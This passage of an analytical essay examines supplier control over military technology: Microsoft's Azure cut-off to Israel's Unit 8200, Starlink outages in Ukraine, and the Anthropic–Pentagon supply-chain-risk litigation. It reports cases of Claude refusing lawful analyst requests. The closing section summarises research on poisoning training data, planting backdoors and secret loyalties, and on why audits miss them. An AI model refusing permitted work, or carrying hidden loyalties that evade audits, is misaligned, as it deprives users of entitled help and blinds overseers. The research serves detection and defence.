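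Microsoft did not open the recordings, because it promises customers that it will not look at their content in this kind of investigation. The reviewers instead studied the company's own financial records, emails and internal documents. A storage bill can show how much data a customer holds and in which country, but not whether the data consists of intercepted calls or logistics records, or whether anybody used it to choose a target.

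This helps to explain why Microsoft found nothing in May but enough to act on in September. It relied on much the same kind of evidence both times, but by the second review outsiders had given it precise allegations to check. Smith thanked The Guardian and wrote that some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft's usage policy had banned mass surveillance of civilians throughout, but the company enforced the ban only after leaks and press reports.

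Microsoft's headquarters may also have known less than its staff in Israel. Tech Times reports that the investigation found the Israeli subsidiary's leaders had not been fully open about how defence customers used Azure, and that its general manager and several other managers left. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that Microsoft's published summary omits these departures. The reforms in Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* include a review of how the company manages employees' security clearances outside the United States. An employee with a clearance may know what a customer is doing but be legally barred from telling headquarters.

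### What the cut-off stopped

Microsoft disabled specific cloud storage and AI subscriptions but kept supplying the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation. It also continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. In a letter to the company, Access Now and other rights groups complained that it had not disclosed which services it had suspended and which it had kept active. Other units may therefore still have been using the same kind of translation tool.

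Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings by the time Microsoft acted, 50 days after the article appeared. According to JNS, The Guardian reported that the unit quickly moved the data out of the Netherlands after the first story, reportedly to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military has publicly confirmed that destination. Access Now's letter mentions an allegation that Microsoft helped move the data to Israel, while Microsoft's summary refers only to public reports that the ministry planned to use a competing cloud. The AI services may have been harder to replace than the storage, but Microsoft has not described what the unit lost.

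On this evidence, the withdrawal ended Microsoft's part in the project but probably did little to stop the project itself. A customer that can copy its data and buy similar storage elsewhere is fairly well protected against a supplier's disapproval, especially with seven weeks' warning.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine had much less protection in 2022. Its commanders and soldiers depend on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to communicate and coordinate operations, according to PBS. Starlink does not rank targets or recommend anything, so the case is evidence about a supplier's power to withdraw a service, not about how suppliers shape advice.

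A Reuters investigation, republished by Insurance Journal (2025), reported that Musk ordered SpaceX to cut coverage in areas including Kherson in late September 2022, while Ukraine was trying to retake the region from Russia. Three people familiar with the order said he gave it to a senior engineer and that staff complied. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) reports that Ukrainian troops lost communications, surveillance drones went dark, and long-range artillery that used Starlink to help aim had difficulty. The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* places the cut near Beryslav, where Ukrainian forces were attempting an encirclement.

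Babel, a Ukrainian news site, reports that Musk has denied giving such an order and that SpaceX called the report "inaccurate". Three sources who agree on the order are substantial evidence, but they are anonymous, and troops can also lose a connection by advancing beyond a provider's coverage area. SpaceX's records of which areas it switched off, and when, could settle the matter, but Ukraine does not have them, a situation Wei and Shu call audit asymmetry.

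A second dispute from 2022 concerns a planned Ukrainian attack on Russian warships off Crimea. A biography of Musk originally said that he ordered coverage switched off to stop the attack. Musk said that there was no coverage there to switch off and that he had refused a request to extend it. According to SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023), the biography linked his decision to conversations with senior Russian officials and to his fear of a "mini-Pearl Harbor". In both versions, Ukraine could not carry out the attack as planned. But refusing to support a new operation, as Musk said he did, is easier to defend than cutting off a service that troops were already using.

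At least one limit has lasted, as PBS reports that Starlink does not work over Russian territory. A Ukrainian planner considering a long-range strike therefore has to check first where Starlink works. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, who has given Musk a state award for Starlink's role in the war, wants him to lift this limit so that long-range drones can stay connected for longer.

Losing a connection affects judgement differently from receiving a biased recommendation. The officers near Beryslav could still decide freely, but without drone video they knew less about the enemy, and without a link they could not pass on orders. They knew that something was missing, whereas an officer whose translation software has quietly become worse gets no such warning.

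### A right to stop and a need to rely

Smith argues that Microsoft has a right to stop supplying a service because it is a company, and companies decide what to sell. The argument is stronger when the customer accepted the terms in advance, as Israel's defence ministry did, but weaker when the terms are vague. Microsoft's May statement describes a ban on using its services in any manner that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". Read literally, that would rule out most of what an army does in combat, so a military customer cannot predict when the company will enforce it.

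Some go further and argue that suppliers have a moral duty to stop. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) presents a joint letter with Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups urging Microsoft to suspend business contributing to grave abuses by Israeli authorities. On this view, a supplier is responsible for its own part, so it matters little that the customer can go elsewhere. Suppliers also face legal risks. The recordings were on servers in the European Union, and Ireland's data regulator has received a formal complaint.

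States need dependable service partly because soldiers who plan an attack around a satellite link can die if it is cut off halfway through. Accountability is another reason, since Ukrainians can vote out their government but not SpaceX's management. A supplier also usually knows less about the military situation than the commander does, and it may be hearing from the other side. Musk's reported fear of escalation was understandable, since a nuclear war would have harmed people far beyond Ukraine. But governments should judge that risk, because they have intelligence and diplomatic channels that a company lacks.

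The hardest question is how much notice a supplier should give. Microsoft discussed its decision with the ministry and gave it a chance to show that it was complying with the terms, while the Ukrainian troops near Beryslav reportedly lost service during an operation. Notice protects soldiers from a sudden failure, but it also lets a customer continue an abuse or move the evidence. Stopping immediately is easier to justify when the customer is using the service itself to commit a serious crime and the supplier has good evidence of it. In the Kherson reports, nobody accuses Ukraine of misusing Starlink, so the case for an unannounced cut there is weak.

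How a service is paid for also matters. In 2022, SpaceX was providing Starlink to Ukraine through private donations and a contract with a US foreign aid agency, according to SBS. The Pentagon announced its own contract only in June 2023. A military contract can specify coverage and notice periods, which a donor has less reason to promise. The company's owner can still order engineers to shut the service off, but the contract can give the customer a claim for damages.

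A supplier does the least harm to troops if it refuses before a contract begins, because they do not yet depend on the service. Microsoft is now tightening the checks it makes before signing national security contracts. But a company cannot foresee every use, and Unit 8200's call archive grew for about three years before the public heard of it.

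## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms for American defence users always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the company set these limits before the Pentagon came to depend on its language model, Claude. For about two years the department did not treat them as a security problem. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every limit. The company kept those two, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, which excludes it from defence work. Two federal courts have since reviewed his decision under different laws, and Anthropic won in one and lost in the other.

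### How Anthropic controls Claude

The most detailed public account of Anthropic's control over Claude is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in the Northern District of California. Anthropic shapes the model in training, monitors its use with live safeguards, and restricts customers through a usage policy. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of versions made for national security users, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

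Training matters most in the middle of an operation, because it affects how the model handles a request even when nobody at the company is watching. According to the appeals court's opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), Anthropic has disabled some tasks outright, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document of general principles. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave examples such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm, and respecting privacy and political freedom. These principles are too general to predict how the model will treat, say, a request to summarise an intercepted death threat. Judge Lin calls Claude Gov specially tailored but does not say how its training differs from the public version's.

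The live safeguards differ much more. For the public version, Anthropic runs software that detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes step in. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block or change an answer.

The usage policy for Claude Gov was also looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two remaining bans and could not see what the Pentagon did with the model.

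Once a copy of Claude Gov is running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement rather than patch it like ordinary software. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test the replacement on prompts resembling real tasks before the department approves it. The government did not dispute any of this in Judge Lin's court. The Pentagon therefore controlled which version it used and when to change it, and Anthropic's influence came almost entirely from choices it had made before delivery.

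### From negotiation to ultimatum

Before the dispute, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform run by the department. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing the military "any lawful use" of the model. Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put the clause in all its AI contracts.

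The appeals court says autonomous use in war could mean that Claude identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do this reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency that can lawfully read one public post may also be free to read a hundred million, which was never practical when people had to do the reading. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

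From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract terms with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Amodei wrote in January that Anthropic based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic staff on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use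 the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Judge Lin later treated the two threats as contradictory, since one assumed the company was a danger to national security and the other assumed it was essential. They are easier to reconcile than she suggests, because an army can need a product and still have reason to doubt it, as Ukraine did with Starlink. The threat to compel Anthropic is harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because a company forced to supply its product would have more reason to tamper with it.

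On 26 February, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He also said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The war with Iran began on 28 February.

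### Two designations and two lawsuits

Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. The main analysis behind the one Judge Lin reviewed was a four-page memo Michael had written the day before. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

The designations rest on separate statutes with similar wording. Section 3252, which Congress passed to protect military computer systems from attack, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it. A company has to challenge a designation under the 2018 act directly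 in the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

Anthropic won one early ruling and lost another. On 26 March, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. On 8 April, three judges of the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while they considered the case. They compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

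MeriTalk explained after the April ruling that Anthropic had lost its Pentagon work but could still work for other federal agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude except on Pentagon work. This was much narrower than the total ban Hegseth had announced. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government's lawyers narrowed it further in Judge Lin's court. They said that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a national security system, although the Pentagon could forbid this in some other way. Code written with Claude could therefore enter a system from which the designation excluded Claude itself.

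### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of the case without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute. Her judgment covers Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation.

She found no basis for the fear of sabotage. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government never identified a technical means of interfering with a running model. On 17 March, Michael repeated the warning in a sworn declaration, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers had said that real-time access was not the department's true concern, and they argued instead that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model before delivering it.

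Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it, and that the government had offered no evidence that the tests would miss a harmful change. (It is harder to establish how well testing can reveal behaviour that a maker has deliberately hidden.) The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. She concluded that the government's only reason specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust.

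The Northern District of California also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public speech. Michael wrote in his memo that the company's risk level had risen partly because it had engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have acted the same way over the contract alone. But its lawyers also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter the model whatever the contract said. If so, signing the clause would not have removed the danger.

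The timing of the designation is weaker evidence of retaliation than Judge Lin suggests. She stresses that it came a day after Amodei's public statement, but it also came roughly when Hegseth had said on 24 February that it would. The complaints about the press in the memo are much harder for the government to explain.

The department had also skipped safeguards that take the place of the usual hearing. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary responsible for intelligence, but Michael supplied it instead, while he was negotiating with the company he was assessing. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but Judge Lin found no sign that anyone had considered one. Ending the contract was an obvious alternative, and Anthropic had offered to help with that.

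She did not accept every claim, finding that Anthropic had failed to show that Trump had violated the constitutional separation of powers. She also noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose its own AI supplier.

### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

The appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

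Much of the case depended on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the 2018 act was about hostile conduct, such as sabotage or malicious code. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that a company that trains restrictions into a model manipulates its design and operation, whatever the company's motive. In a passage quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". He called the manipulation a "certainty" rather than just a risk, because the company openly trains Claude to refuse some uses.

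The majority accepted that such a model might fail to do a lawful task when the military needed it. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after deployment. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates.

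| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | Judge Katsas for the majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applied? | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can be a supply chain risk? | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product, with good or bad motives |
| What did Anthropic's restrictions show? | An open disagreement about contract terms, with no sign of planned sabotage | That Claude might not perform a lawful task when needed |
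| Why did the Pentagon act? | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had notice and a chance to reply beforehand | Yes, it got prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards |

The majority held that the two rulings can coexist because the statutes differ. That is plausible for the meaning of "supply chain risk", since "any person" is broader than "an adversary". The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile, because Judge Lin saw the dispute as punishment for speech and the appeals court saw it as a failed negotiation. Part of the difference comes from what each court reviewed. Judge Lin considered a government-wide ban, a boycott by contractors and Trump's insults, while the appeals court reviewed one department's formal decision about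 its own supply chain.

Judge Henderson argued that the majority had stretched "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The statute's wording gives some support to both readings. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" suggest that "manipulate", the general word at the end of the list, also means something hostile, but "extract data" is in the same list and can describe an innocent act.

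A broad reading, under which training a model to refuse is enough to meet the definition, could also cover the maker of any large commercial model, since all such models have restrictions trained into them. In EdgeRunner's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused far more often than Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Read this way, the definition does little to distinguish one supplier from another, and the defense secretary chooses whom to exclude. He must still find in writing that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and he must give the company a chance to respond. How much these conditions limit him depends on how closely judges check his reasons.

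Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October, when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

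The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Until the court acts, both the exclusion from Pentagon work and Judge Lin's judgment against the wider measures stand.

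### Refusals and a military operation

The majority relied on real refusals as well as possible ones, writing that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. PJ Media lists requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. An analyst may well need help with all of these, so the Pentagon's concern had some basis. Even Lawfare, in an early critique that found serious legal problems with the designation, accepted that Claude raised some concerns about reliability.

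One of the refusals is weak evidence about Claude Gov because it involved the public version of Claude. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used that version in 2025, and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. Judge Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or carelessness, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

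None of the refusals on these lists clearly involved autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Summarizing an intercepted threat for an analyst, for example, involves neither. If general training caused the refusals, deleting the two disputed clauses from the contract would not have prevented them. A supplier can sign an "any lawful use" clause and still deliver a model that refuses lawful work, so the clause is a poor test of whether the model will do that work.

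Testing is a better one, though it has limits. If a model refuses none of 1,000 test prompts, evaluators can be 95 percent confident that its true refusal rate is below about 0.3 percent, provided that the test prompts resemble the real ones. At 0.3 percent, a staff that made 200 separate requests during an operation would have about a 45 percent chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.997²⁰⁰). A planner would have to allow for that, for example by keeping a second model or an analyst ready.

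Judge Katsas wrote that a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. According to RedState, media reports that Anthropic put in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January.

Judge Lin described a smaller incident. An unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a Pentagon software supplier, and Michael described the comment as questioning Claude's use in the operation. The record Lin reviewed did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or the morality of the mission. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use. Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

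An executive's question could not have changed how an already installed model behaved that day. But the Pentagon could reasonably wonder whether a company with doubts about one mission would supply the next version on the same terms. The question was a reason to negotiate firmer delivery terms or find a second supplier, but much weaker evidence of a plan to sabotage anything.

### Did Anthropic have a veto?

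In his announcement on X, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A veto is normally a power to stop something another person has decided to do. Anthropic had no such power over a running copy of Claude Gov, because it could not see the requests or switch off the model. If a military staff had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from the press, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200, or not at all.

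The best evidence for Hegseth's claim comes from a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two bans. In his memo, Michael recast this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin described it as an offer to make an exception to the usage policy, and she found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations.

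Both descriptions are fair, but the offer was probably worse for a commander than a flat ban. With a ban, the staff know in advance that they cannot use Claude for a task and can plan around it. If they can request an exception, they may build a plan that depends on Claude and then have to wait for the company to answer, perhaps with only minutes left to decide. The exception was meant as a concession, but it would have given Anthropic a say in individual operations that it did not have under its ordinary terms.

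In his public statement of 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. A contract clause disclaiming any veto over operations would put that principle in writing and could rule out objections to particular missions. It would answer Hegseth's accusation fairly well, but it would do less to answer Katsas, whose reasoning depends on what a company can build into the model before delivery. A maker can disclaim every veto and still supply a model whose general training leads it to refuse a lawful request.

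A contract could address that problem more directly by listing military tasks, setting a maximum refusal rate for each, requiring notice of any change in training, and granting the right to keep an older version running. These terms would give the Pentagon a better idea of what the model will do than an "any lawful use" clause would.

The ban on lethal autonomous warfare would also be an unusual veto, because it applies when no person decides on the strike. An officer who uses Claude to assess a target but makes the decision personally could stay within Anthropic's terms. The ban still removes the officer's option to delegate the decision to the machine. Delegation can make sense against incoming missiles and drones, but a language model would be a strange tool for this when simpler automatic defences already exist.

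### Who may set the limits

Neither court decided whose values should govern military AI. Judge Lin ruled on whether the government had followed section 3252 and the Constitution, and the appeals court ruled on whether the 2018 act allowed the exclusion. Neither ordered the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms or Anthropic to sell without them. A person could agree with the majority about the meaning of "manipulate" and still think Anthropic's two bans wise, or agree with Judge Lin about retaliation and still think a company should not set such bans.

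The government's case rests on accountability. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the appeals court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a vendor who can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made a similar point after the April ruling, writing in a post quoted by MeriTalk that military authority does not belong to "a tech company".

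Americans can vote out a president who misuses surveillance, but they have no such power over Amodei. If every supplier adds its own limits, what the military may do will depend on which products it buys. Supporters of Anthropic's two bans might object if a supplier with different politics refused to let its model help defend an ally, but a general right to impose limits would protect that supplier too.

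Anthropic replies that declining to sell something is different from governing. It did not try to stop the Pentagon from buying another model, and Amodei offered to help with the switch. A democracy also limits what the state can make private companies do and protects people who criticise the state. On surveillance, the company can accept that Congress should write the rules and still decline to sell a tool for activities that Congress has not yet considered.

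This reply is strongest when the customer has other suppliers, but the Pentagon had come to rely on one. A refusal by a sole supplier, even a polite one, has a large effect on what the military can do. However, the Pentagon was partly responsible for its dependence, and it had accepted Anthropic's limits while it was becoming dependent.

Ending the contract in the ordinary way would have let the government decide what its forces do and Anthropic decide what it sells, as each has the better claim to do. Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors went well beyond this, since it would have punished the company for work unrelated to defence. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban and did not defend it in court.

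### Who knows where a model fails

Amodei also argued that Anthropic understands Claude's weaknesses better than its customers do. A model's maker often does, because it has watched the model fail in training and can compare versions. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers run their own tests of each version, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts the military sends to Claude Gov. On classified work, the department may well know more about the model's mistakes than the company does.

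Knowing the model's exact error rate would not settle whether to use it. Suppose tests showed that Claude chose a valid target 95 percent of the time. By the threshold rule, someone who thinks a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target would require a rate above 90 percent and accept Claude, while someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad would require a rate above 99 percent and reject it. Anthropic can help measure the error rate, but elected officials and commanders have a much stronger claim to decide how much worse a wrongful strike is than a missed target. Anthropic may still decline to supply a weapon that it thinks will kill the wrong people.

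Amodei based the ban on autonomous warfare largely on what "today's technology can safely and reliably do", so better models and shared test results could weaken that objection. The two sides could agree in advance on what evidence would be enough. Test results could not resolve the disagreement over mass surveillance, because that objection is only partly about mistakes. A more accurate model would reduce accidental collection, but it would also make it easier to monitor millions of Americans deliberately.

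## Influence hidden inside a model

Anthropic stated its two bans openly, so the Pentagon could read them, argue about them and look for another supplier. An outside party that wanted to shape military advice secretly could accept any contract terms and hide its influence in the model itself, in three main ways. An attacker can tamper with the text a developer collects for training, without entering the company. An employee or intruder can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. Somebody who controls the training can give a model a secret loyalty, so that it favours one person or group while appearing to work normally. These methods overlap, since tampering with training data is a common way to create a backdoor.

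*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) credits Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) with identifying secret loyalties as a separate danger, one that could help a small group carry out a coup. An ordinary backdoor links a fixed trigger to a fixed response. For example, a targeting aid might call a vehicle harmless whenever a certain phrase appears in a report. A model with a secret loyalty can also favour its beneficiary in situations that nobody planned for. It might slightly underrate any plan that threatened a particular general's position.

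### How few documents are enough

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, which almost anyone can add to. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would be a huge amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

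A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, those 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

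One person could write 250 documents, so this attack doesn't need a state's resources. Gibberish is about the easiest failure for a staff to notice. The attack could still deprive a headquarters of its software at a bad moment, but it would not quietly change the advice. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors can survive safety training, and that training a model against bad behaviour can hide a backdoor instead of removing it. But they did not plant their backdoors in the original training text, so nobody has yet settled how dangerous a few poisoned web pages are to a finished military model.

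### What a secret loyalty takes

Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first models with narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to encourage violence or sabotage that would help one politician. The models were to do this only if the user already held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. In new conversations that met this condition, all three models showed the loyalty about 70 percent of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5 percent of conversations that did not meet the condition and at most 1 percent of those about a different politician.

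The researchers achieved this precision by also training the models on similar conversations in which they should refuse. A model trained without those examples encouraged extreme action in 22 percent of the conversations that lacked the condition and in 19 percent of those about another politician. Skipping this step would therefore make an attacker's model easier to detect.

The researchers used 60,237 conversations to train the loyalty, whereas they got a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger to work every time after 896 examples. Someone who can only plant pages on the web would struggle to supply that much suitable material. A secret loyalty is therefore more likely to come from somebody who controls a training run, such as a developer's management, an employee or a contractor who adapts a model for military use. A skilled attacker might need less data, since the researchers did not look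 for the smallest data set that would work.

### Traits in lists of numbers

A contractor can check fine-tuning data for suspicious passages, but harmless-looking data may also change a model. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers alone. The second model sometimes came to prefer the same animal, although the data never mentioned it. They called this subliminal learning.

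If this worked reliably for political loyalties, reading the data to check it would offer little protection. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. In their tests on open models, the preference passed to the second model only when the addition was neither too small nor too large, and it disappeared when they retrained the whole model.

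The effect also depended on the system instructions. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers about its favourite animal. After training on numbers from a model that favoured wolves, the rate reached 50.4 percent under the instructions used in training, but only 12.9 percent with no instructions. An attacker could not rely on such an unstable channel, but an auditor who tested this model without its usual instructions would have missed most of the change. A buyer should therefore test a model with the exact instructions its staff will use.

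Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models. Nief and colleagues could not examine how those models are fine-tuned, because OpenAI does not publish the details, so their results don't show that the effect is equally fragile in the commercial models a military is most likely to buy.

### How much auditors can find

Most customers can test a model only as a black box, by sending it requests and reading the answers. Lamerton and Roger tried five such methods on their loyal models, including asking directly about hidden loyalties and writing the start of an answer for the model to complete. They varied how much the auditor knew and collected 30 answers for each combination of method, model and level of knowledge.

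| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty, three main models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden goals | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that activates this one | 0% |
| The politician it favours | 0–17%, depending on method and model |

An automated auditing program did no better at the first three levels. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing possible beneficiaries and conditions systematically, but the number of conversations required grows quickly. Testing 100 possible beneficiaries under 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations, and the right pair might still not be among those tested.

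Simple backdoors are easier to detect. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a method that feeds a model's answers back to it as new requests and watches for backdoor behaviour, without the tester needing to know the trigger. The method detected backdoors in five of six models, while repeating the same request succeeded for one of 120 combinations of request and model. The method missed one model design entirely. With only six models, the true detection rate could be from about 36 to more than 99 percent.

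Access to a model's internal settings helps but does not solve the problem. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. Some obeyed harmful requests after a trigger, and some labelled dangerous messages as safe. Others became hostile whenever a certain person came up, so there was no special phrase to find. *ToxScreen* assumes a defender who can examine the model and knows what behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy for comparison.

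Three methods that search for a trigger mathematically never found it. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its limits whether or not it has a backdoor. A much simpler method worked wherever the backdoor was effective. It tried about 24,000 words or word fragments one by one on some 150 prompts and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. But the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates and tested each candidate in the position used in training. This search takes about 3.6 million model answers, and a full search would take about 86 billion if the trigger could be any pair of candidates.

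Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They also noticed that some poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak or scored much higher or lower on truthfulness tests. A buyer could treat either change as a reason to investigate, even without finding a trigger.

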